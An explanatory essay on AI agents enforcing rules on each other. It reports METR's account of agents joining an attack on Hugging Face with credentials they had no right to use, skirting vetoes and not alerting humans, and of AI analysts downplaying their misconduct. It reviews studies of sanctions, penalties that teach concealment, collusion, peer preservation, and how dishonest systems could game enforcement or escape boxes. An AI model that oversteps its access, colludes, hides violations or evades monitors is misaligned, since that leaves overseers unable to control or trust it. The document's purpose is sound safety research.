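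Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and METR found none that concluded otherwise in the transcripts it examined on this point. Some also had ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because that seemed too risky ethically, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

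METR describes one agent that stayed out entirely, the one that had recognised another's uploads as malicious. But refusing to join does not enforce a rule on the others, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. A search of all its transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some decided against it because they thought reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to contact anyone and didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority. One agent that found a private key in some logs used the board to call for urgent containment.

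OpenAI had not given these agents any duty to police each other, so the incident shows that enforcement did not arise on its own among them, not that a mutual enforcement scheme failed. The case is also hard to generalise from. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many agents had impossible tasks, which pushed them towards cheating. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had in some cases included collaboration with other agents, so they may have treated requests from the board as legitimate instructions.

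The free-rider problem doesn't explain the silence very well. METR did not notice agents free-riding on each other's work. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances of success. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to run such an experiment, but agreed after others urged it to. Some of these agents believed they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose. Even so, agents were willing to make sacrifices for the group on the message board, though they rarely considered the people outside it.

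The agents also joined mainly to learn about or gain access to the program that would score their work, rather than to help peers. METR's AI assistants classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had this motive, while only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. A reward for reporting might have appealed to agents that cared so much about their scores, but they were also looking for ways to cheat and could have tried to manipulate the reward too.

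In at least one case, one agent stopped another. An agent was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email on ethical grounds, and the first complied. The vetoing agent was probably taking part in the attack too. So even agents engaged in a serious violation could enforce a limit when they were asked for their judgement and could give it in a single message.

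The agents had developed a veto system to coordinate their work, along with "holds" that told others to wait. The vetoes often worked, but an agent in a hurry could easily get around them by leaving too little time to object. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

In METR's own investigation, AI analysts described other agents' misconduct too charitably, even though, unlike the agents in the attack, they had a duty to report it. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the analyst's account did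 not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and said the first might have made it sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no sign that the analysts were lying deliberately, but it could not rule it out.

### Agents that learn to punish

Artificial agents can learn to enforce rules if their environment rewards it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) studied this in a simulated world where agents collect berries and learn by trial and error from the points they receive. Some berries are poisonous, but the harm comes later, so agents have trouble working out which berry caused it. In some versions of the game, eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and agents can punish others for it. The punishment comes soon after the act, so agents learn more easily to avoid the berry,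 and they do better with the taboo than without it.

The "silly rule" of the title is a second taboo, on a harmless berry. It helped agents learn both to punish violations and to obey the rules, probably because it gave them more violations to practise on. This suggests a use for minor rules at the electricity company. Serious violations are so rare that an enforcer might never see one before it has to act, but it could practise on small offences that the company stages or creates by adding minor rules. With these extra rules, agents would also sometimes punish each other over things that do no harm.

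The simulation does not address the free-rider problem. An agent that correctly punishes a violator gains a net 15 points, so enforcement benefits the punisher from the start and requires no sacrifice for the group. The punisher also needs no one to verify its report, since the game itself determines whether the target broke a taboo. The result shows that agents can learn to police each other under these conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so at a loss, or whether language models would learn the same habits from rewards like these.

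### Giving models a duty to report

Several agents in the Hugging Face incident had decided that reporting was not their task, but a developer can assign it to them. Anthropic does so in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, a document of principles that it uses in training. The constitution asks Claude to report rogue behaviour by other AIs, as well as its own, to the people responsible for its work, even if they have not asked. It also asks Claude not to help other AIs, including its own copies, behave in this way.

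Other parts of the constitution might have the opposite effect. Kahn notes that it includes a promise by Anthropic to try to preserve the weights of models it no longer offers, which could suggest to Claude that preventing a model's deletion is an important goal. The constitution also instructs Claude not to help anyone harm others. "Others" seems from the context to mean people, and the text contains no explicit instruction to preserve other models. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also cited harm when it refused to help shut down a peer.

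Haiku's refusals are weak evidence about whether the duty to report works. Anthropic released that model in October 2025, before it published this version of the constitution, and the peer in the experiments had not gone rogue. A better test would give Claude a peer that had clearly broken a safety rule, and compare how often Claude reported it with and without training on the clause. The test should also vary how well the two had worked together, because the earlier experiments suggest that Claude would find an old partner hardest to report.

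Even a duty to report that Claude followed reliably would bind only Claude. In a group of agents from several developers, the others might have a weaker instruction or none. If they shunned agents that report, Claude alone would lose their cooperation, while they shared the benefits of enforcement. The company running the group could require every agent to report and provide a channel for reports, which would also help agents that don't know whom to contact. But under the constitution, Claude should take its concerns to people and is not authorised to sanction a peer on its own, so the response to a violation that unfolds in seconds would still have to wait until someone read the report.

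## Punishing an AI system for non-compliance

After staff at the electricity company read a report about the repair agent, they have to decide what to do to it. In the earlier example, it lost its permission to spend money and most of its peers' cooperation. A human employee would probably mind these losses a great deal, but they matter to an AI system only if they interfere with something it is trying to achieve.

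### What an AI system can lose

Idowu and colleagues start from human penalties, such as fines and bans on bidding for public contracts, and look for equivalents for AI agents. For an agent still in training, the closest equivalent to a fine is a lower reward. Designers can apply it to the agent's recent actions as well as its latest one, so that the steps leading up to a violation also lose value. With a language-model agent, a platform can reject the offending output and make the agent try again under tighter rules. It can also lower the agent's trust score, which it uses to assign the most valuable work.

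The company could instead take away some of the agent's abilities, such as the use of a communication channel, a tool or shared memory. It could also exclude the agent by limiting it to a few partners under close scrutiny, suspending it for a fixed period, or expelling it permanently. The most severe penalty is deletion, which the Sheriff in *Trustworthy Computing* may use against a rogue agent.

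Some of these sanctions protect the company even if the agent is indifferent to them. For example, an agent without spending rights can't rent another server. But these sanctions work only after somebody has caught the agent. To prevent the first violation, a penalty has to influence the agent beforehand, either because training has already shaped its behaviour or because the agent considers the threat when deciding what to do.

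### When a violation does not pay

Suppose an agent does weigh the threat. It gains $G$ from a violation if it gets away with it and loses $F$ if the enforcers catch it. If they catch it with probability $p$, the violation is worth $(1-p)G - pF$ on average. It doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which means

$$p \ge \frac{G}{G+F}.$$

The table shows three cases. The last column assumes that the agent keeps its gain even after the enforcers catch it, which changes the condition to $p \ge G/F$.

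| Case | $G$ | $F$ | Chance of catching it needed | Chance needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small violation | 10 | 90 | 10% | 11% |
| Very valuable violation | 10,000 | 90 | 99.1% | No chance is high enough |
| Small violation by an agent that expects replacement | 10 | 9 | 52.6% | No chance is high enough |

In the third case, the agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the company will replace it soon anyway. It then expects to lose only a tenth as much from a penalty that takes away its future, so $F$ falls from 90 to 9. This case may be common, because companies replace their models often. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were in a similar position, since they expected to fail their tasks whatever they did.

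The chance $p$ of a sanction depends on every step that leads to it. If a peer notices 90 percent of violations and reports 70 percent of those, and an overseer confirms 80 percent of the reports, then $p$ is about 50 percent. That is more than enough for the first case, far too low for the second, and slightly too low for the third.

The penalty $F$ has a ceiling because an agent can't lose more than everything it has and expects to have. This limits how far enforcers can rely on raising the penalty, even though that seems easier than improving detection. They can't make the penalty for trying to seize power much higher than the penalty for serious fraud, although the gain from seizing power could be thousands of times larger.

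Research on human offenders has found that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment, as *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes. An agent that followed the formula would give certainty and severity almost equal weight. With $G = 10$, $F = 90$ and a 5 percent chance of being caught, a violation is worth 5 points on average. Doubling the chance reduces this to zero, and doubling the penalty reduces it to half a point. Language models may not follow the formula, so designers can't assume they respond to threats as this agent would or as human offenders do.

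### Why a successful escape removes the threat

Enforcers can punish an ordinary violation long after it happens, because the agent will still be there whether they find an incriminating invoice next week or in an audit next year.

An agent that has escaped can no longer be punished, so the threat of a penalty depends on the chance of catching the agent before the escape is complete. Suppose the company would discover 99 percent of outside copies within a month, but only 20 percent within the first hour. With a penalty of 90 points, a 99 percent chance of being caught would deter any violation worth up to 8,910 points. If an escape takes an hour, the relevant chance is 20 percent, which deters only violations worth up to 22.5 points.

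Deterrence is therefore weakest against escape, where the scheme needs it most. An AI system that escapes stands to gain a lot, faces a limited penalty, and leaves enforcers little time to act. Barriers that slow an escape could help deter it by giving enforcers more time.

### Trained habits and weighed threats

A penalty in training lowers the agent's score after a violation, and the learning process then makes the behaviour that led to that score less likely. This works without any threat, even if the agent doesn't know that a rule exists.

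In an early example, *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) simulated two competing platforms that each charged one price to buyers and another to sellers. The programs setting the prices used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run profit. After 500 million rounds, they measured collusion on a scale from 0, the profits of normal competition, to 1, the profits of full collusion. It was about 0.3 in a plain market and above 0.7 in markets where users benefited strongly from the presence of other users.

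They then subtracted a penalty, equal to a coefficient $\rho$ times the amount by which a platform's prices exceeded the market average, from the score used for learning. In the two markets they tested, the level fell back to 0.3 when $\rho$ reached about 0.2 or 0.3. Higher penalties could push it below zero, meaning the platforms earned less than they would have in normal competition.

The penalty doesn't affect two platforms that already charge the same high price. If one platform charges 12 and the other 10, the average is 11 and the first platform is penalized for an excess of 1. If both charge 12, neither is penalized. The penalty probably worked because it fell on whichever platform raised its price first, so prices rarely climbed together. It was also part of the learning rule, so nobody had to detect or report anything, and no program could avoid it.

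Trained behaviour can look like a response to threats when it isn't one. Earlier researchers saw Q-learning sellers cut their prices when a rival undercut them, and concluded that the threat of retaliation kept prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this by switching learning off and forcing one seller to change its price. A forced price increase set off the same "retaliation" as a price cut. In 914 of 1,024 pairs, the sellers returned to their old pattern from any starting point. The sellers kept colluding because they never tried anything else, even though undercutting would have been profitable.

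A company could make the same mistake about obedient agents. If the repair agent never rents outside servers, staff may credit the penalty when the agent has simply never tried renting them. This habit might be more reliable than a threat because it doesn't depend on $G$, $F$ or $p$. But it might disappear once a new situation leads the agent to try the violation and learn that it benefits from doing so.

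### How penalties teach concealment

Training can penalise only detected violations, so it favours any behaviour that avoids detection, whether the agent has stopped breaking the rule or has become better at hiding its violations.

Suppose a violation again earns 10 points if it goes undetected and loses 90 if it is caught. The trainers catch half of the open violations, so an open violation scores −40 on average. They catch only 5 percent of the hidden ones, and hiding takes 2 points' worth of effort, so a hidden violation scores 3 on average. Obeying the rule scores zero. Training that strengthens whatever scores best will first discourage open violations, then encourage hidden ones if the agent ever tries one.

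Doubling the penalty would solve the problem in this example, because a hidden violation would then score −1.5. But if the trainers never catch hidden violations, a hidden violation scores 8 however large the penalty is. Only a better detector would help then, and the agent may learn to evade that one too. The company could keep one detector out of training and use it only to check the trained agent. This stops working if staff retrain the agent whenever that detector flags a violation, because the detector then becomes part of the training.

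There is some evidence that training can leave hidden misbehaviour in place. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers trained models to be deceptive, and the deception survived later safety training and stayed dormant until something triggered it. These experiments do not show that penalties cause concealment, because the researchers had trained the deception in. The small OLMo model described earlier comes closer to showing this. After further training, it copied a peer's weights less often but more often behaved honestly only when monitored. Its developers had not specifically penalised either behaviour, though, so the change could have another cause.

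The risk of concealment is a reason to apply some sanctions outside training. If the company withdraws the repair agent's spending rights without changing the model, the penalty doesn't train the agent to hide violations better. The agent might still work out how to hide them by reasoning if it keeps a memory of the case.

### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want to make compliance profitable without relying on an agent's values. They tested the idea on language models running two firms that sold the same two products. The firms chose how much of each product to make and could collude without communicating if each took a different product for itself. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing against themselves or each other.

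One program watched the firms' output for signs of collusion, and another applied sanctions. A firm first received a warning. If the signs continued, it paid a fine of 35 percent of its profit for the round, rising to 75 and then 100 percent, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it had to stop production for several rounds. Two rounds of good behaviour earned a credit that reduced the penalty. Each round, every firm read a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

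| 90 runs under each set of rules | Average collusion, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban only | 3.0 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.8 | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini playing against itself colluded more under the ban than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion for every model and every pairing. This is probably the best evidence that penalties can change how language models behave without retraining.

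However, the threat alone was rarely enough. The programs took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. One GPT-5 Mini firm faced a penalty rate of 100 percent of its profits in round 25 and still hadn't had a clean round. Total profits fell by only about 16 percent, and the fines account for part of that.

The collusion score also depends on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, both of which the monitoring program watched. A firm that spread its production to satisfy the program would automatically score better, even if it found another way to keep prices high. The notices also told firms to diversify, so some of the improvement may have come from that advice. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the advice from that of the fines.

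### Punishment by peers

The sanctions in that market came from a program the firms couldn't influence. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead let language models punish each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60 percent and was then shared equally. Before contributing, each agent joined either a group whose members could punish and reward each other or a group without sanctions. A punishment cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from its target, while a reward cost 1 token and gave its recipient 1.

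If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, one that keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15.4 tokens compared with contributing them all. The other six can wipe out this gain by spending one token each, which takes 18 from the cheater. That is only a twentieth of the 20 tokens each agent has for sanctions, although every agent would still rather leave the punishment to the others.

The models hardly used punishment. People who had played a similar game handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the models' ratios ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 0.88 for one version of o3-mini. Some groups cooperated well anyway. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the people did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are unsure whether the models understood deterrence or merely preferred pleasant interactions.

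Models trained to reason at length often did worse. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its choices and joined the group with sanctions only 28 percent of the time. One of its explanations was that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff where nobody could enforce cooperation. The agents that most needed a penalty could avoid it by not joining, which suggests that membership in an enforcement scheme has to be compulsory. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

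### Telling agents that someone is watching

If agents respond to the chance of being caught, just telling them that someone is watching might improve their behaviour. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested this with two sellers that set prices over 300 rounds, both run by a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The paper measured collusion on a scale like the one Chica and colleagues used.

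| What the sellers' instructions included | Collusion level |
|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.442 |
| The government is monitoring your behaviour | 0.278 |
| The government is monitoring your thoughts | 0.439 |
| The government is monitoring both | 0.278 |

The paper describes the improvement as marginal, and the margins of error for 0.442 and 0.278 overlap. In another version, the instructions hinted that cooperating with the competitor would be profitable. Telling those sellers that the government was monitoring their thoughts raised the level from 0.323 to 0.621.

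Warnings about penalties also failed. Telling sellers to avoid collusion raised their average price from $1.67 to $1.90, and adding that fines could be catastrophic for the business raised it to $1.96, more than a monopolist would sensibly charge. Profits fell, so the instructions seem to have confused the model. Stronger models may not respond as poorly as this small one did. GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, reduced its collusion from 0.202 to zero when its instructions forbade it.

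The paper also tested real fines, set by a "Warden" that ran on the same small model. With two sellers, the collusion level fell slightly, from 0.442 to 0.393. With three, it rose from 0.154 to 0.308. But the Warden had instructions to fine the sellers as little as possible, and it took only about 3 to 4 percent of their profits. Without fines, the two sellers earned about 23 percent more than they would have by competing, so fines that small could not have made collusion unprofitable even if every violation had led to one.

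Reading an agent's written reasoning might not tell enforcers whom to punish. The researchers could move the collusion level from 0.013 to 0.781 by altering the model's internal activity while it reasoned. Another copy of the model read the written reasoning and estimated the chance of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout. None of the seven judge models detected the change. The researchers think the sellers' written reasoning was a poor guide to what they did, but don't think the sellers were hiding anything.

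The paper recommends judging agents by their behaviour in tests before they are allowed to set prices in real markets. An agent that recognised the test could price competitively during it and collude afterwards, which the paper compares to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015.

### Agents that don't mind punishment

All these calculations assume that being caught leaves the agent worse off. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which this assumption failed. An agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept offending. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict. For Anchor, $F$ was zero or negative, so even certain detection would not have deterred it. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

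Nearly all the sanctions went to one agent, so the study is effectively a single case, but the lesson is plausible. What counts as a penalty depends on the agent's goal, and enforcers may not know the real goal of a misaligned system. If the repair agent's only goal is to finish repairs, losing its trust score is a penalty only if it leads to fewer repairs.

Other simulations seem to show the opposite. In *Law in Silico* (2025), agents running on the model Qwen2.5-72B committed fewer thefts and assaults when they expected harsher punishment. But these agents were playing human citizens, so the result shows that the model has learned that people fear punishment, not that it has anything to fear itself.

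### Copies and new names

A bad record penalizes an agent only while it stays attached to that agent. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change 1 percent of "Model A", release it as "Model A.1" and start again with a clean reputation. Nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a new one.

An agent that can discard its record won't lose more for a violation than it would by taking a new identity. If it loses 2 points by renaming itself, a 90-point penalty effectively shrinks to 2, and the chance of detection needed to deter a 10-point violation rises from 10 to 83 percent. The company could put every newcomer on a probation that deducts 50 points, which would lower the required chance to 17 percent, but honest newcomers would lose those points too. Brin's hardware kernels and the registries in later designs are meant to avoid this by making identities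 hard to replace.

Copies remain a problem even with registration. If the repair agent cares about repairs and not about its own survival, deleting it is little penalty as long as another copy continues the work. The company could make the penalty real by suspending every copy, but it would then lose all its repair agents because of one violation, and each copy would have a reason not to report the others' violations.

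*Guardrails Between Agents* suggests relying more on courts, contracts and liability, which apply to the organisations that run agents. A company can't avoid paying for damage by renaming its model. This approach works for false advertising or price-fixing, but it is less useful when an agent escapes, since the owner may have lost control of it and may be unable to pay for the harm it does.

### Penalties that are too harsh

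Severe penalties also discourage useful behaviour, because enforcers sometimes punish the innocent. Suppose the company wants to deter a violation worth 10,000 points and catches 40 percent of violators. The penalty must then be at least 15,000 points. If enforcers also punish 1 percent of innocent actions by mistake, every ordinary action carries an expected loss of 150 points. A cautious repair agent would refuse any job worth less than that.

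Idowu and colleagues expect this problem to be worst for cooperation. If agents are sanctioned for anything that resembles collusion, they may stop sharing weather forecasts or coordinating repairs.

Harsh penalties can encourage worse violations. If the company deletes any agent that rents an outside server, an agent that has already rented one faces no further penalty for attempting a full escape. If penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence, the agent still has a reason not to try.

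Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had similar concerns when they built their market. They set the monitoring program to avoid false alarms, even though this meant missing some early collusion, and the second program rejected 244 requests for a suspension because the evidence had not persisted long enough. In the runs with sanctions, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average. That is soon enough for price-fixing, where later fines can recover some of the money, but an agent that needs only one round to escape would do so before receiving its first warning.

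## Collusion and how many enforcers must be trustworthy

Penalties deter violations only if the enforcers apply them honestly. When the repair agent rented its outside server, two of the electricity company's other agents confirmed the breach and the rest cut off the repair agent. If several of them had been misaligned, they could have denied the breach, accused the buying agent instead, or told different peers different things. A mutual scheme can still work with some misaligned members, and computer scientists have worked out how many.

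### The two-thirds rule

A faulty computer in a network may send different answers to different neighbours. Engineers call this a *Byzantine fault*, after the puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several generals surround a city and must decide whether to attack. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors who may tell anyone anything. The loyal generals must all reach the same decision, and a few traitors must not be able to push them into a bad one.

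In a group of three, one dishonest agent can keep the other two from agreeing. Suppose the buying agent tells one peer to suspend the repair agent, but a second peer says it was told the opposite. Either the second peer is lying, or the buying agent gave them different orders. The first peer must follow the order if the buying agent is honest, and since it can't tell the two cases apart, it has to follow the order in both. For the same reason, the second peer must follow whatever order it received. A dishonest buying agent can therefore get one peer to suspend the repair agent while the other keeps working with it.

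A fourth member solves the problem. The three peers tell each other what they heard from the buying agent, and each goes with the majority of the three versions. If one peer lies, the two honest versions outvote it. If the buying agent lied, all three peers still end up with the same three versions, so they reach the same verdict. In general, Lamport and colleagues showed that a group of $n$ members can cope with $f$ faulty ones only if

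$$n \ge 3f + 1.$$

Ten members can tolerate three faulty ones. The company's twelve agents can also tolerate only three, and adding a thirteenth would raise the number to four. The procedure requires many messages because members also pass on what others reported. With ten members and up to three faulty ones, spreading one member's opinion takes 3,609 messages.

The limit disappears if members sign their messages in a way nobody can forge, because a member that gives two different orders then leaves proof. AI systems can easily sign messages this way, and the posse in *Trustworthy Computing* already relies on digital signatures. But signatures ensure only that the honest members agree. If a group of ten decides by majority vote, six dishonest members can still acquit a guilty peer with properly signed votes.

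The honest members also have to judge the evidence correctly. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That may be true of battle plans, but whether the repair agent rented the server has a correct answer. If three of ten agents are dishonest and three honest ones misread the invoice, the wrong verdict wins by six votes to four.

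### Why copies barely count

The two-thirds rule doesn't give the probability that too many members are faulty. The table shows this probability for a group of ten, assuming that each AI model independently has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and that all copies of a misaligned model are faulty enforcers. The middle column applies to unsigned messages, and the last column to a majority vote with signed messages.

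| Members of the group | Chance that four or more are faulty | Chance that five or more are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 10% | 10% |
| Two models, five copies each | 19% | 19% |
| Three models, with four, three and three copies | 10.9% | 2.8% |
| Four models, with three, three, two and two copies | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Ten different models | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Adding copies of one model doesn't make the scheme safer, because they all share the same faults. A hundred enforcers could in theory tolerate 33 faulty members, but if all of them are copies of a model with a 10 percent chance of being faulty, the risk of failure is still 10 percent. Splitting the enforcers between two models is worse, since either model can ruin the scheme. One model can easily dominate a population, as in the Hugging Face attack, where about 95 percent of the agents were copies of one model.

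The last row is probably too optimistic, because different models share many errors and may also share causes of misalignment. But a misaligned model might still enforce most rules honestly if it has nothing to gain from seeing them broken.

### The Multi-Box protocol

A majority vote is useful only if the majority is honest, and people may have no way to check whether it is. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes identifying the honest members of a group from their answers alone, without human judges. The members are superintelligences, systems that surpass people in every kind of thinking, and each is isolated in its own box.

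The systems can interact only through a shared record. A system might post a proof that it is aligned, ask to modify itself, or report a hidden message in another system's post. The others vote on each item without seeing each other's votes, and they gain reputation for correct votes and lose it for incorrect ones. A system that exposes a hidden message receives an extremely large reward, and the system that wrote the message is terminated immediately. To leave its box, a system needs a high reputation and a proof of alignment that several other high-reputation systems have approved. After the first release, a released system also checks each new candidate.

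To decide which votes are correct, the protocol looks for the largest set of systems that agree with each other at more than a chosen rate. This set is called the *consistent group*, and the protocol treats its majority view as the truth. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Honest students will give the same answer, while liars have to guess.

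If two honest systems make mistakes independently with probabilities $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, they agree with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2) + \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2.$$

With error rates of 5 percent each, they agree on 90.5 percent of items. Negozio assumes that any pair with at least one dishonest member agrees on only half, as if by tossing coins. With enough items, the honest systems then stand out. For $n$ systems, $m$ items and a safety margin $\gamma$ between the threshold and the expected agreement rates, the protocol identifies exactly the honest group with a probability of at least

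$$1 - 2\binom{n}{2}e^{-2m\gamma^2}.$$

For ten systems, 500 items and a margin of 0.1, this is 99.6 percent. The proof needs only two honest systems, however many dishonest ones there are. That is a much weaker requirement than the two-thirds rule, but the proof depends entirely on the coin-toss assumption.

The assumption fails if dishonest systems follow the same simple policy. Suppose five of nine systems approve every proof because each wants to escape and expects lax standards to help. They always agree with each other, without exchanging a message. If half of the proofs deserve approval, they agree with the four honest systems only about half the time. The five approvers are then the largest consistent group, so the scheme treats their votes as correct, and the honest systems lose reputation whenever they reject a bad proof.

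Negozio argues that liars couldn't settle on the same false definition of alignment, because there are infinitely many. But each vote has only two options, so any two systems that are both wrong about an item give the same answer. The professor's question works because a car has four tyres. If the professor had asked whether there was a flat tyre, all the liars would have said yes. In a large group answering yes-or-no questions, pairs must agree, on average, at least about half the time, so the assumption is close to the best case for the protocol.

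The reward system also gives a dishonest system a reason to vote correctly almost always and lie only when it matters, because release depends on a good reputation. If it lies on 1 percent of items and otherwise makes as many mistakes as an honest system, it will agree with an honest one 89.7 percent of the time. Two honest systems agree 90.5 percent of the time, and over 500 items, chance alone could easily produce a larger difference. The dishonest system would join the consistent group, and one of its few lies could help release a dangerous peer.

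Negozio acknowledges that the protocol depends on someone first working out how to build secure boxes and sufficiently different superintelligences. Using more boxes also raises the risk that at least one system escapes. If each of ten systems independently had a 2 percent chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be about 18 percent.

Negozio also argues that hidden messages can't support collusion if nobody detects them, since "undetected means unreceived". But the intended recipient might detect a message and not report it, depending on how the reward for reporting compares with what it gains from silence.

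### What silence is worth

Suppose two of the company's agents ignore each other's violations, and each gains $s$ points per round as a result. A point in the next round is worth only $\delta$ points now, perhaps because the agent might be replaced before then. Economists call $\delta$ the *discount factor*, and it lies between 0 and 1. If the silence lasts, it is worth

$$s + \delta s + \delta^2 s + \dots = \frac{s}{1-\delta}.$$

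An agent that reports its partner gets a one-time bounty $B$ but loses these gains. It will therefore be willing to stay silent as long as

$$\frac{s}{1-\delta} \ge B.$$

If $s$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.95, the bounty has to be above 20 points, even though the agents gain only one point per round. With $\delta = 0.99$, it has to be above 100. Patient agents with long futures therefore require the largest bounties. An agent that expects to be replaced soon is hard to punish, as the previous section explained, but a small bounty should be enough to persuade it to report.

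This model assumes that agents stay silent because they gain from it. In the peer-preservation experiments, models protected their peers without any reward, so a bounty that is large enough in theory might still fail.

### Outbidding the violator

A violator can also pay for silence directly. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, described a firm with an employer, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts whose quality the employer can't observe, so the supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the supervisor earns a fixed wage and can't take secret payments, he has no reason to lie, and the employer pays only the wage for the information.

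If the worker can secretly pay the supervisor, they both do better when the supervisor reports fewer faults and they split the gain. In this extreme example, the supervisor is useless, so the employer is better off not hiring one. To get an honest report, the employer would have to pay the supervisor more for reporting faults than the worker would pay to hide them.

The same applies to AI enforcers. If the repair agent loses 90 points when someone reports it, it would offer up to 90 points for silence, so the bounty for reporting has to be more than 90. Harsher penalties therefore require larger bounties. A penalty of 15,000 points, like the one in the previous section, would require a bounty of more than 15,000, which would also create a strong incentive to make false accusations.

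Extra witnesses can help, because the violator has to bribe all of them. If eleven peers know about the server, the repair agent can offer each of them only about 8 points, so a bounty of 9 points for any witness that reports would outbid it. In the volunteer's dilemma, extra witnesses made silence more likely because each wanted someone else to report, but a bounty gives each witness a reason to be the one that reports.

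Tirole expected most hidden payments to take forms other than money. An AI agent could offer computing time, a good reference or its own silence later. Tirole cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting office and the French tobacco monopoly, where it was very hard to get information from foremen about their own workshops, as evidence that supervisors side with the people they supervise.

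An enforcer could also accept payment for not looking at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to such deals and found conditions in which the employer can ignore them. In an AI scheme, these deals might be harder to discover than false reports, because an enforcer that never looked leaves no false record.

Tirole's supervisor is more useful if the employer can later observe something related to the true quality and base the supervisor's pay on it. The company could similarly reduce the buying agent's reward whenever an audit finds a violation that the agent should have noticed. This might work for false invoices, but a lower reward after an escape would come too late.

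A violator that expects a large gain can also offer a bribe bigger than the penalty it would face. An agent that stands to gain 10,000 points could promise half of them to a peer that stays silent. The peer would have to believe the promise, and agents that break rules may have trouble trusting each other.

### Would superintelligences check each other?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could solve this problem of trust by reasoning about each other's code to work out whether a promise is binding. Schemes that play the systems off against each other would then fail, because the whole group could probably behave like a single agent.

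In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs tiny machines, and another checks the designs on people's behalf. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't have to know what the checker wants, because it can commit to giving half of the universe to any agent that checks and approves its designs. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains far more by approving a dangerous design than by exposing it. The designer could also hide in its design the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker would notice this code, but people would not.

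The two AIs don't need similar goals to collude. Each only has to prefer a share of the universe to whatever people offer for an honest check. Yudkowsky argues that people can't join such a deal because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. With twenty superintelligences and humanity, he argues, the natural outcome is that the twenty "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

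Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences could not verify such commitments, so the argument gives no reason to expect today's agents to make these deals, although they may collude in simpler ways. It also doesn't establish how intelligent a system would have to be to verify them, or whether people could get enough help from less capable systems first.

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued earlier that designers can prevent collusion even among very capable systems. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, was mainly concerned with AIs that answer questions, and listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

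| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| A few systems | Many systems |
| Collusion can succeed with only some of them | Collusion fails unless all of them take part |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Free communication | Few and limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that are hard to observe |
| All the systems know about these circumstances | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

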